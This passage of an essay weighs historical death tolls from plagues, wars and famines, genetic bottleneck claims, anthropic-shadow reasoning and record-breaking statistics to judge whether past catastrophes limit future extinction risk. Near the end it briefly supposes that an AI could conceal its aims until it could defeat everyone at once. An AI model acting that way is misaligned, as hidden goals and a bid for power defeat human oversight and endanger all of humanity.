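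If Benedictow is right, the plague's arrival in Europe is no longer evidence that China had it first, though China could still have caught it from the steppe or had outbreaks of its own. Fabiano reasons that Asia was probably hit hard too, because the disease came from there and Asia had more than half of the world's people. This is a guess about where an epidemic would spread, and Fabiano admits that there are almost no records from Asia. Without China, the estimate falls from 10% to 7%.

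### Justinian's plague

The same bacterium caused an earlier pandemic, which reached Constantinople in 542, under the emperor Justinian. Some estimates of its toll are nearly as high as those for the Black Death. Steinhardt puts it at 14.9% of humanity, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* repeats an estimate of 19%, and the highest toll on Wikipedia works out to 24%.

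None of these death tolls fits the region's population. According to the data Fabiano uses, Europe, North Africa and the Middle East had about 54 million people in the year 500, or 21% of humanity. Steinhardt's 39 million deaths between 541 and 549 would be 72% of them. The 100 million at the top of the published range is almost twice the number who lived there.

Estimates based on the death rate in Constantinople are much lower. The historian Dionysios Stathakopoulos estimates that the plague killed about 80,000 people there, a fifth of the city. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that Muehlhauser applied the same rate to the entire Byzantine Empire and got 5.6 million deaths in the first wave, or 2.2% of humanity. In Fabiano's worst case, every affected region lost a fifth of its people, which comes to about 4% of humanity.

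Even these figures may be too high. In *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (2020), White and Mordechai describe a dispute between "maximalists", who think the plague killed between a quarter and a half of the empire's people within a few years, and historians who think this is greatly exaggerated. In *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), Newfield, Izdebski and colleagues took the second view. They searched laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen, ancient DNA and burials for signs of a demographic collapse, and found continuity instead.

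The historian Peter Sarris replied in 2021 that they had misread the evidence. The University of Cambridge's summary of his article describes a burst of emergency legislation between 542 and 545. Justinian issued one law to prop up the banks and another to control wages, because workers were taking advantage of a labour shortage. The government also began minting lighter gold coins. Geneticists have found the plague bacterium in skeletons from a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire, so the disease travelled far beyond the big Mediterranean cities.

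Sarris's evidence shows that the plague frightened the government and disrupted the economy, but a death rate of either 15% or 50% could have done that. The lack of mass graves and DNA is also weak evidence about the death rate. *The Justinian Plague*, on medieval.eu, explains that the bacterium leaves detectable DNA only if it got into the victim's blood. It adds that until recently nobody had identified a plague victim in the burial grounds of Constantinople, although the most vivid descriptions of the epidemic come from that city.

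The two camps have since started to work together. In *The First Plague Pandemic in the Byzantine Empire* (2025), Stathakopoulos, Newfield and colleagues, including the sceptic Lee Mordechai, blame part of the disagreement on specialists not understanding one another's methods, and set out to identify the gaps in the evidence.

Even if the maximalists are right that the plague killed half the empire, it would still have killed a much smaller share of humanity than the Black Death. If a fifth of the empire was 5.6 million people, half was 14 million, or about 5.5% of humanity. Deaths in Persia and western Europe would raise that share somewhat.

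### The 1918 influenza and COVID-19

Even with good modern statistics, estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza range from about 17 million to 100 million. Fabiano prefers the lowest figure, which comes from a 2018 study, and argues that any toll above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as population losses that did not appear in censuses. Our World in Data uses 50 to 100 million. It objects that the 2018 study extrapolated from rich countries with good death records, while many sources found that influenza killed a larger share of people in poor countries. An earlier estimate put deaths in India alone at 18 million.

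I find the objection fairly persuasive, so the table's central figure is 50 million. But little evidence supports the 100 million figure. Fabiano traces it to a paper that added up about 50 million deaths, with a remark in its last paragraph that the real toll might be up to twice that. Even 100 million deaths would be only 5.4% of humanity.

Dattani puts COVID-19 deaths at 19 to 35 million. Most of the uncertainty is about low- and middle-income countries, where many deaths still go unrecorded.

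### Wars and missing taxpayers

The figures for old wars are less reliable than those for plagues. The clearest case is the An Lushan rebellion, which broke out in Tang China in 755. The census counted about 53 million people that year and about 17 million in 764. If all 36 million missing people had died, the rebellion would have killed 13% of humanity in eight years, more than Fabiano's estimate for the Black Death.

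Most of the people missing from the second census were probably still alive. The census was a tax register, and the government needed local officials who answered to the capital to keep it up to date. During the rebellion, the government lost control of whole provinces, and millions of people fled south or stopped registering, so the census missed them even if they survived. Steinhardt uses 13 million deaths, a little over a third of the difference between the two counts. That gives 4.6% of humanity, but we can't determine from the censuses whether a third is the right proportion.

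Death tolls for other Chinese wars have the same problem. In a comment reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jim Terry attributes 40 million deaths, or 10% to 25% of humanity, to the wars of the Three Kingdoms in the third century. That toll, too, is roughly the difference between the population counted by a strong state and the population counted by a much weaker successor.

Terry estimates that the Mongol conquests killed 100 million people, or 20% to 25% of humanity. Steinhardt estimates 41 million, or 9.3%, and Muehlhauser, in *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, estimates about 10% for Genghis Khan. The agreement between Steinhardt and Muehlhauser is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because everyone who estimates the Mongol toll relies on the same few sources. The main ones are Chinese registers from before and after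 the conquest, which have all the faults of the Tang registers, and chroniclers who report more dead in some cities than are likely to have lived there.

Another problem is that Steinhardt's dates run from 1206 to 1405, a period that includes all of the Black Death and a famine that killed about 6 million people in China in the 1330s. A toll based on the fall in population over those two centuries would include the victims of both. I would treat 9% as a rough upper limit on the share of humanity the Mongols killed, and give the 22% in the table very little weight.

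Estimates for the world wars are more reliable, but Steinhardt's tables still give different death tolls for the Second World War. One lists 70 million deaths, or 3.1% of humanity, and another lists 91 million, or 4.0%.

### Three choices that move the maximum

People who agree on how many died and when could still disagree about which event was the worst, because they would also have to decide how long an event can last, which deaths belong to it, and whether to count people who were never born.

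The 2022 tournament's five-year limit rules out the Mongol conquests. The draft of Steinhardt's essay assumes that most of the conquests took place over 133 years, so about 0.3% of humanity died in an average five-year period. The same draft gives a guess of 1.5% to 2% for the worst five years. The limit also rules out the Americas, where the worst single epidemics, in Mexico in 1520 and 1545, each killed less than 2% of humanity.

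The Black Death comes closer to meeting this test than Scott Alexander suggested when he said that it took decades. Smaller outbreaks continued until about 1690, but the first wave crossed Europe between 1347 and 1352. On Fabiano's figures, deaths in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa over roughly five years amounted to about 7% of humanity, and any deaths in China at the same time would push the total towards 10%. So the worst disaster on record came close to the tournament's 10% threshold, and nobody can say with confidence whether it reached it.

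Long windows also distort the death fraction, because an event that lasts two centuries mostly kills people who were not yet born when it began. Fabiano has this problem with Justinian's plague, which kept returning until 750. Dividing a toll of 30 to 50 million by the 4.5 billion people born in that period gives 0.6% to 1%. Dividing it by the 253 million alive around the start gives 12% to 20%. Neither result is comparable with the Black Death's 10%, because the first calculation spreads the deaths over everyone who lived through any part of the pandemic, and the second treats two centuries of deaths as if they had happened at once.

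Counting linked disasters as one event raises the share of humanity killed. Steinhardt lists the Taiping rebellion as killing 2.2% of humanity on its own and 4.7% together with the drought and famine that accompanied it. Muehlhauser combines the First World War with the 1918 influenza and gets 4.1%. If the years from 1914 to 1945 are treated as a single crisis, adding the Russian Civil War and the Second World War brings the total to about 147 million deaths, or 8% of the people alive in 1914.

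The most extreme combination is the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. There is some reason to combine them, since the plague reached Europe after Mongol troops besieged the Italian trading post of Kaffa, in the Crimea. Together, the 41 million and 45 million deaths amount to 19% of humanity, but they were spread over two hundred years.

The right version depends on the comparison. People who forecast deaths from AI would presumably include deaths from a famine or war that an AI disaster set off. The death tolls of past wars should then include the famines and epidemics those wars caused. But this requires evidence that the war caused the other disaster, not just that both happened in the same decade, and it is doubtful whether the First World War caused most of the deaths from influenza.

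**Missing births.** Historians often estimate a toll by subtracting the population after a disaster from the population before it. The difference includes people who emigrated and children who were never born. For the Americas, Our World in Data subtracts 5.6 million people in 1600 from 54 million in 1492 and reports 48 million deaths. But nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have been dead by 1600 anyway. The subtraction measures how far the population fell short of replacing itself, because of deaths from disease and violence and births that didn't happen. That number could be higher or lower than the number of people the conquest killed. The resulting 9.7% of humanity is therefore a population decline and an uncertain guide to the share killed. Steinhardt's toll of 26 million gives 5.2%.

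The effect can be large even for a short disaster. The Great Chinese Famine killed about 1% of humanity. If it also prevented as many births as it caused deaths, anyone who counted both would report 2%. For the argument about extinction, missing births should stay out of the count, because the first premise is about how many people an event killed. (They matter for whether a population recovers afterwards.)

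### The largest credible share

The Black Death killed about 10% of humanity, the largest share for any single disaster that ran its course within a decade. The credible range is roughly 5% to 17%. The 5% figure requires assuming that Asia escaped and that Europe lost fewer people than most specialists now think. The 17% figure requires both applying Benedictow's death rate to all of Europe and assuming heavy losses in China. That combination is hard to defend, because Benedictow rejects the Chinese origin that would make those losses likely.

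Counted over a century or two, the estimated death tolls of the Mongol conquests and the depopulation of the Americas also come close to 10% of humanity, but the evidence is much weaker. Counting the Mongol conquests and the plague as one event raises the maximum to about a fifth. Estimates above a quarter depend either on a Wikipedia death toll that would require China to have lost nearly all its people, or on counting everyone missing from a Chinese census as dead.

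The first premise can therefore be that no recorded disaster killed more than about a fifth of humanity, and that the worst probably killed about a tenth. Extinction would kill six to twenty times the share of humanity that the Black Death did, depending on where in the credible range the plague's toll falls. A sceptic could accept Steinhardt's 27% and still point out that almost three-quarters of humanity survived.

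## What does the record leave out?

Written records cover less than 2% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. A catastrophe far worse than the Black Death could have happened before writing existed. People also could never find human extinction in their own past, because no one would be left to look. Either gap could make the record look more reassuring than it should.

### Collapses before writing

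Most claims that humanity once nearly died out come from genetics. Geneticists look for a *population bottleneck*, a period when genes suggest that a population was very small. Fabiano explains the method with an urn that holds eight red balls and two blue ones. You draw a ball ten times, putting it back after each draw, and the ten colours you drew make up the next generation. The chance that all ten are red, so that blue disappears for good, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the next generation has only five balls, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Small populations lose genetic variants faster. If people today have less genetic variety than a steadily growing population would have kept, geneticists infer that the population was once small.

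The number they estimate is the *effective population size*, which reflects only the people who contribute genes to the next generation. It is usually smaller than the number of people alive. The anthropologist John Hawks warns in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen* that it might be smaller by orders of magnitude. It can also fall without anyone dying. The standard formula for a population with unequal numbers of fathers and mothers is 4 × fathers × mothers / (fathers + mothers). With 1,000 of each, the effective size is 2,000. If only 300 of the men have children, it drops to 923.

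Fabiano ranks a collapse around 10,000 BC above the Black Death. Genetic studies suggest that the effective number of men fell by 60% to 80%, with no similar fall among women. Wars between early settlements may have killed many men, but Fabiano grants that surviving women having children with the winners may have mattered just as much. The fall therefore doesn't measure the share of people who died, which could be far lower.

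About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano in Indonesia produced the largest eruption of the last two million years. Science News' *Eruption early in human prehistory may have been more whimper than bang* describes the hypothesis that made Toba famous, which is that particles from the eruption blocked sunlight and cooled the planet, plants died, and only a few thousand people survived.

Hawks calls this a myth and quotes a 2018 paper by Chad Yost and colleagues, who found little change in the vegetation of East Africa's southern Rift Valley after the eruption. They also argue that climate models had overstated how much sulphur dioxide it released by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that rapid cooling in the northern hemisphere had begun a few hundred years before the eruption. Hawks adds that Neanderthals, who lived in some of the coldest places, show no obvious drop in numbers at the time.

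Archaeologists on the South African coast found more than 400,000 artefacts below, within and above a layer of Toba ash, National Geographic (2018) reported. People apparently stayed there for thousands of years after the eruption. But the team suggested that the coast was a refuge because it would have stayed milder than the interior. This site alone therefore can't show that people elsewhere were safe. People also lived through the eruption at a site in the lowlands of north-west Ethiopia, according to UT Austin News' *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* (2024). A mild coastal climate is a less likely explanation there. Smithsonian Magazine adds that people there ate more fish in dry periods.

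The genetic evidence doesn't look like the trace of one global disaster either. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimates that between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, effective population size fell to 74% of its peak among the Khoisan of southern Africa, 31% among the Yoruba of West Africa, 9% among Europeans and 8% among Asians. A small group that leaves home takes only part of the population's genetic variety with it, a *founder effect* that doesn't require anyone to die. Yost and colleagues attribute the most recent bottleneck, about 50,000 years ago, to the founder effect of the migration out of Africa.

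Fabiano is more sympathetic to the Toba hypothesis, and thinks the evidence favours a fall of 40% to 90% in the effective population outside Africa. But Fabiano's dates for this fall range from 120,000 to 20,000 years ago, and it took hundreds of generations. A population that shrinks by 1.2% per generation loses about 90% of its members in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and the decline could be too slow for anyone alive to notice.

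Genetics can't rule out a short catastrophe, though. *Brief Population Bottlenecks Are Beyond The Genetic Streetlight* reports that current methods can't detect bottlenecks of just a few generations, and would miss a sharp one at the time of Toba. If the eruption killed half of humanity and the population recovered within a century, today's genomes might show no sign of it. The case against a sudden mass death at Toba therefore depends mostly on archaeology and climate records.

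In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu, Hao and colleagues inferred from the genomes of 3,154 living people that humanity's ancestors shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. Before the collapse, the breeding population had been between 58,600 and 135,000, according to Science News' *Extreme cold may have nearly wiped out human ancestors 900,000 years ago*.

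Their method, FitCoal, starts from a table of how many people in the sample carry each genetic variant, and searches for the population history that best fits it. But very different histories can produce nearly the same table. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history that has only a mild decline but would produce almost the same table as the severe collapse. They then simulated DNA from the mild history and ran three methods on it. Two roughly recovered the mild decline, but FitCoal wrongly reported a sharp, severe bottleneck.

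Deng and colleagues also noticed that Hu and colleagues had found the collapse only in African populations. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a collapse 900,000 years ago should have left traces in the DNA of both. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, reported that a model with the collapse fits the genetic data worse than a comparable model without it.

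Archaeologists doubted the result from the start. Nicholas Ashton of the British Museum said that a global crash doesn't fit the archaeological and fossil evidence. The researchers who reported the crash replied that the people then living in Europe and Asia might not have been ancestors of modern humans, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That would reconcile the genetic result with the other evidence, but it would also mean that only one of several human populations nearly died out.

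The collapse that Hu and colleagues describe probably didn't happen. If it did, the population fell by almost 99% and then stayed small for nearly 5,000 generations. The initial fall could have been a sudden mass death, but the dating is too coarse to distinguish a bad decade from a slow decline over thousands of years. Geneticists have proposed other bottlenecks, including one in Africa between 190,000 and 130,000 years ago, but Sjödin, Sjöstrand and colleagues found no support for that one in *Resequencing data provide no evidence for a human bottleneck in Africa* (2012). None of the known candidates is good evidence of a short disaster that killed a larger share of humanity than the Black Death.

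### The anthropic shadow

An *observation selection effect* is a distortion that arises because only survivors are there to look at the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect leads people to underestimate the disasters that could have killed everyone. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, anyone alive afterwards should expect to find such a catastrophe in their past with probability

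PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the danger if they took their own history at face value:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and a giant eruption hits 500 of them (P = 0.5) and leaves survivors on 50 of those (Q = 0.1). Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 have an eruption in their past, so the survivors would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it was really 1 in 2. The true chance is 5.5 times their estimate, so η is 5.5. As Q approaches zero, η goes to infinity, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust estimates from history for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

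In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom warned that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security" about events that destroy whole planets. For evidence that our survival doesn't bias, they used the Earth's relatively late formation. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before one struck. They concluded that such events happen less than once per billion years.

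The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this worry is a mistake, because it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose people have lived through eleven periods and find exactly one eruption in their past. They know that an eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of killing everyone, but not whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

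- If it is 1 in 2, the probability of surviving all eleven periods is 0.14%. If it is 1 in 11, the probability is 39%. Being alive therefore favours the lower chance by a factor of about 280.
- Among those who survive, the probability of finding exactly one eruption is 39% if the chance is 1 in 2, and 10% if it is 1 in 11. The count of eruptions therefore favours the higher chance by a factor of about 3.9.

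The combined evidence favours the lower chance by a factor of 280 / 3.9, or about 72. Seeing one head in eleven coin flips would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same factor. According to Thomas, the 5.5 comes from considering only the count. Survivors with a long enough history can trust the frequency they observe.

Thomas argues that survivors can learn from their own survival, even though they could not have observed anything else. He imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and could have watched the people on Earth die out. She can clearly treat their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

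This reply depends on a contested assumption about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Thomas thinks they should do so in ordinary situations, when they already know who they are. Others would apply the rule to an imaginary starting point where people don't yet know who they are. In that case, a hypothesis on which fewer people ever live can gain support just because someone learns who they are, and the coin and volcano cases may no longer have the same answer. Thomas's view seems more natural, since otherwise the probability of an ordinary coin flip's outcome could depend on how many people would be born as a result.

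### How much does survival prove?

The dispute makes little difference to the best-known estimate of natural extinction risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). It then rules out rates that would make humanity's 200,000 years of survival too improbable to believe. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, the probability of lasting that long is 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it is one in a million. The paper concludes that the natural rate is likely below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which are about 0.1% and 0.7% per century.

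One test for survivorship bias assumes that humans need time to become "observers", beings who can study their own history. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, however slow, the upper limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two. When extinction rates are high, the few species that become observers do so unusually quickly, so they see a short past. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the rate is low.

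The limits on the extinction rate fail only if observers almost never appear early. Suppose that becoming an observer always takes exactly 200,000 years. Every observer would then look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the extinction rate, and could infer nothing about the rate from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the average species died out after 10,000 years, they calculate that only 1 in 200 million would last for 200,000 (the formula actually gives about 1 in 485 million). To reject the limits on these grounds, one has to think that early observers are even less likely than that. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the timing wasn't so rigid.

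They also compared their limits with evidence that human survival can't distort in the same way, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and how long extinct human relatives lasted. Both are consistent with the limits. Thomas objects only to the correction, which he thinks the original calculation didn't need. Someone estimating natural risks would therefore make either a small adjustment or none.

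None of this transfers directly to AI, because the calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since prehistory. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how easily a new danger could exceed the limits. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of those odds would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the conservative limit.

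### The missing middle

The argument from death fractions also relies on the fact that no recorded disaster seems to have killed a third or a half of humanity. Observation selection barely affects this fact.

In the formula for η, Q is the chance that humanity survives, not the share of people who do. Suppose a disaster that kills 90% of people leads to extinction 5% of the time. If it strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, 475 of those 500 still have survivors. That leaves 975 inhabited planets, and 475 of them, or 49%, have the disaster in their past. The true chance was 50%, so η is only 1.03. The distortion would be even smaller for a disaster that kills half of people. If disasters of this kind had been common, people today should be able to find evidence of them.

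The absence of disasters that killed between 30% and 90% of humanity is informative if severity rises smoothly towards extinction. If Steinhardt's rule (an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent) holds all the way up to extinction, events that kill at least 30% of humanity are 3.3 times as frequent as extinction, and events that kill at least 90% are 1.1 times as frequent. There should therefore be about 2.2 disasters that kill between 30% and 90% for every extinction. The table shows what follows if the rule held throughout recorded history. The table doesn't rely on humanity's survival as evidence, so even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow can use it.

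| Extinction rate per century | Expected disasters killing 30–90%, in 50 centuries | Chance of none in 50 centuries | Chance of none in 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.0015% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 33% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 89% | 96% |

*Calculated on the assumption that disasters strike independently and at a constant rate.*

A smooth hazard with a 10% extinction rate per century should have produced about eleven such disasters since the invention of writing, so the record almost rules that rate out, but it is compatible with a rate of 1%. The last column allows for poor early records. Historians still can't say how many people the Black Death killed in China, and a disaster that halved the world's population in 2500 BC might have left no account that anyone would recognise. The evidence is weaker if only the last twenty centuries count.

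The result also depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier. If disasters ten times as deadly were a hundred times as rare, there would be about ten middle-range disasters for every extinction. At a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of seeing no middle-range disasters in fifty centuries would then fall from 33% to 0.7%.

For prehistory the argument is weaker, because genetic methods would miss a crash that lasted only a few generations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly make up for this by looking at other species. If humanity had survived the Toba eruption only by luck, other species should have suffered devastating losses too, and people can observe those losses because human existence doesn't depend on whether chimpanzees survived. Most great apes show no bottleneck around that time, with eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans as possible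 exceptions. Although short crashes among apes might also be hard to detect, a wave of extinctions would not be.

Some dangers would kill either everyone or no one. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a different state, an event called vacuum decay that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. Vacuum decay could not kill just 40% of humanity, so the lack of disasters on that scale doesn't help us estimate how likely it is. Only our survival, or evidence such as the ages of planets, can do that.

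AI systems could cause accidents and attacks of every size, in which case disasters that kill a large minority of humanity should be more common than extinction. But a few years without one would be only weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. At an extinction risk of 1% per year, close to Evan Hubinger's estimate, Steinhardt's rule gives a 94% chance of no disaster in the middle range over three years. An AI could also conceal its aims until it could defeat everyone at once. As with vacuum decay, there might then be no partial disasters to observe, however high the risk.

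## How often does a catastrophe exceed the previous worst?

Every record-setting catastrophe was unprecedented when it happened, so a lack of precedent doesn't rule out a worse one. Statistical results on how often records are broken, and by how much, can be applied to the worst catastrophes of the last 22 centuries. They suggest that a new record in the next few hundred years is quite possible, but that one ten times as large as the last is much less likely.

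### The chance of a new record

A *record event* has a larger death fraction than every earlier event in the series. Suppose someone writes the death fractions of 18 catastrophes on cards and shuffles them. The largest number is equally likely to be on any of the cards, so the chance that it is on the last one is 1 in 18. Real events behave like shuffled cards if they are independent (the size of one doesn't affect the size of the next) and if they all come from one unchanging distribution. After n events, the chance that the next one sets a record is then

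1 / (n + 1)

Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, makes the same argument with sticks of different lengths. The argument holds for any continuous distribution, so a forecaster can use the rule without knowing how rare the worst disasters are.

The expected number of records follows directly. The first event always sets a record, because it has nothing to beat. The next does so with probability 1/2, the one after that with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number after n events is therefore

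1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

This sum grows very slowly. It is about 5.2 after 100 events and 7.5 after 1,000.

Steinhardt's list has 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Under the rule, the next such event has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of being the worst so far, and the 17 should have produced about 3.4 records.

The chance that at least one of the next m events sets a record is m/(n + m). Since 1500, events of this size have occurred about twice a century, so the chance of a new record in the next hundred years is about 2/(17 + 2), or 10.5%. The chance reaches one half after 17 more events, or roughly 850 years. The average wait for a new record is infinite, as Wergen notes, because a few records are so extreme that almost nothing ever beats them.

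### The size of the jump

How far a new record exceeds the old one does depend on the distribution. Suppose death fractions follow a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α). The number α is the *tail index*, and a smaller α makes extreme events more likely. If the old record is M and the next event beats it, the chance that it is at least k times as large is

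(kM)^(−α) / M^(−α) = k^(−α)

The old record cancels out. Multiplying by the chance of any record at all gives

P(next event is at least k times the old record) = k^(−α) / (n + 1)

Wergen reports the same result for long series, under the name "geometric records". Steinhardt finds that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent, which corresponds to α = 1. With α = 1.6, they would be about a fortieth as frequent.

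| Next event is at least | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| as large as the old record | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 times as large | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 times as large | 1.1% | 0.42% |
| 10 times as large | 0.56% | 0.14% |

*Calculated for n = 17. These are chances per catastrophe that kills at least 1% of humanity, not per year.*

The choice of α doesn't affect the chance of a new record, but it changes the chance of a tenfold jump by a factor of four. Seventeen events, many with disputed death tolls, provide little data for estimating α.

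The formula allows death fractions above 100%, which are impossible. If the Black Death killed 27.2% of humanity, the figure Steinhardt uses, a tenfold jump would require 272% of humanity to die. If it killed 10%, a tenfold jump would mean extinction, but the whole 0.56% would come from the part of the curve beyond 100%. That part could be counted as extinction, since a disaster with more than enough force to kill everyone would kill everyone. Even then, the formula probably overstates the chance of extinction, because the last survivors are probably harder to reach than the first victims, so the true curve should bend downwards before 100%.

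An upper limit also affects how far each new record exceeds the last. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) explains that the margins between successive records tend to grow when a distribution has a heavy tail and shrink when it has an upper bound. Death fractions may show both patterns. They can look like a power law between 1% and 10%, but after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, no later one could kill more than twice that share.

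The 1 in 18 figure also uses only the number of past events. Someone who trusts the power law can make a better estimate by including the size of the record. With α = 1, an event that kills at least 1% of humanity has a 10% chance of exceeding the Black Death if the Black Death killed 10% of humanity, as Fabiano estimates, and a 3.7% chance if it killed 27.2%, as Steinhardt estimates. The 5.6% from the simple rule lies between the two.

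### Which events have held the record

The table lists, in order, the events among the 17 that held the record on at least one way of counting. One pair of columns uses the figures in Steinhardt's draft. The other replaces the figures for the three pandemics with the central estimates given earlier.

| Event | Deaths, Steinhardt | Share, Steinhardt | Deaths, central estimates | Share, central estimates |
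|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin's wars of unification in China, 230–221 BC | 2 million ● | 1.0% ● | 2 million ● | 1.0% ● |
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | 39 million ● | 14.9% ● | 5.6 million ● | 2.2% ● |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–63 | 13 million | 4.6% | 13 million ● | 4.6% ● |
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 122 million ● | 27.2% ● | 45 million ● | 10% ● |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 41 million | 2.2% | 50 million ● | 2.7% |
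| Second World War, 1939–45 | 70 million | 3.1% | 70 million ● | 3.1% |
| Number of records | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

*● marks a new record.*

There were three or four records by share of humanity killed, and the rule predicts 3.4. This is a weak test of the rule, because two or five records would also have fit it.

The sizes of the jumps are harder to interpret. On the central estimates, each new record was a little more than twice the one before. The formula's median jump is 2 if α = 1 and about 1.5 if α = 1.6, and three jumps are too few to show which value of α is right. On Steinhardt's figures, the record rose almost fifteenfold from Qin's wars to Justinian's plague, then less than doubled. If those figures were correct, the record would already have risen more than tenfold once.

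That jump probably comes from flaws in the list, which gives Justinian's plague a toll too high for the region's population and has no entries between 221 BC and AD 541. *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World* lists two severe epidemics in the Roman Empire during that gap, in 160–180 and 249–270. Both lasted too long to qualify as a whole, but about 2 million deaths within a decade would have matched Qin's wars. Either epidemic could have held the record for a time and split the large jump into smaller ones.

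By raw deaths, the central estimates give six records. If the 17 tolls were independent and came from one distribution, six or more records would occur only about 7% of the time. Statisticians sometimes count records to check those assumptions. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) does this with financial returns and finds that record losses occurred about as often as the assumptions predict, while record gains occurred too often to be independent.

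The likely reason here is population growth. About 200 million people were alive during Qin's wars. By 1939 there were 2.3 billion, so a disaster that killed the same share of them would have killed over eleven times as many people. Wergen describes a similar model of sport, which Yang proposed in 1975. If the number of athletes grows exponentially, records keep falling at a steady rate even without better training. Dividing death tolls by world population removes this effect. By that measure, neither the 1918 influenza nor the Second World War comes close to the Black Death.

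The Black Death killed the largest share of humanity of any catastrophe on the list, and eleven of the other catastrophes came after it. Luck alone could easily explain why none of them exceeded it. If the 17 events were put in random order, the chance that the largest would be among the first six is 6/17, or 35%. The Black Death's record therefore need not mean that humanity has reached some natural limit or become safer.

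### Planners who treated the past maximum as a ceiling

A past maximum is a poor upper limit on future events, even when the underlying process doesn't change. If a river gauge has 75 years of data, the chance of a flood higher than any on record in the next 50 years is 50/125, or 40%.

The river Ahr in western Germany flooded in July 2021, during a disaster that killed more than 180 people across the country. The highest flow measured at the Altenahr gauge before then was 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016. Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023) gives the official hundred-year flood, the flow expected once a century on average, as 241. Climate Change Post's *Germany's 2021 flood could have been much worse* puts the 2021 peak at three to more than four times the previous record.

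The officials who calculated the hundred-year flood knew that rivers sometimes exceed it, but they made the mistake of relying on a continuous record that began only in 1946. From that record alone, hydrologists later estimated that a flood like the one in 2021 should happen less than once in 100 million years. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) calls this estimate very unrealistic and reports that adding reconstructed floods since 1804 changes it to about once in 10,000 years.

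Even 10,000 years is probably too long. Researchers at the University of Bonn (2021) calculated that the Ahr carried about 1,200 cubic metres per second in 1804, similar to the peak in 2021. Scientific Frontline's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026) reports sediment traces of at least three other floods of comparable strength in the past 1,500 years. Four such floods in 1,500 years is about one every 375 years.

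The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a clearer case of planners adopting the past maximum itself. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built it, the company took the highest wave it expected from the tsunami that followed the Chilean earthquake of 1960, which gave 3.1 metres. National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) traces how that estimate rose to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In March 2011 the water reached 15.5 metres at the plant. (Water can run up higher on land than the wave stood at the shore, so the heights are not perfectly comparable.)

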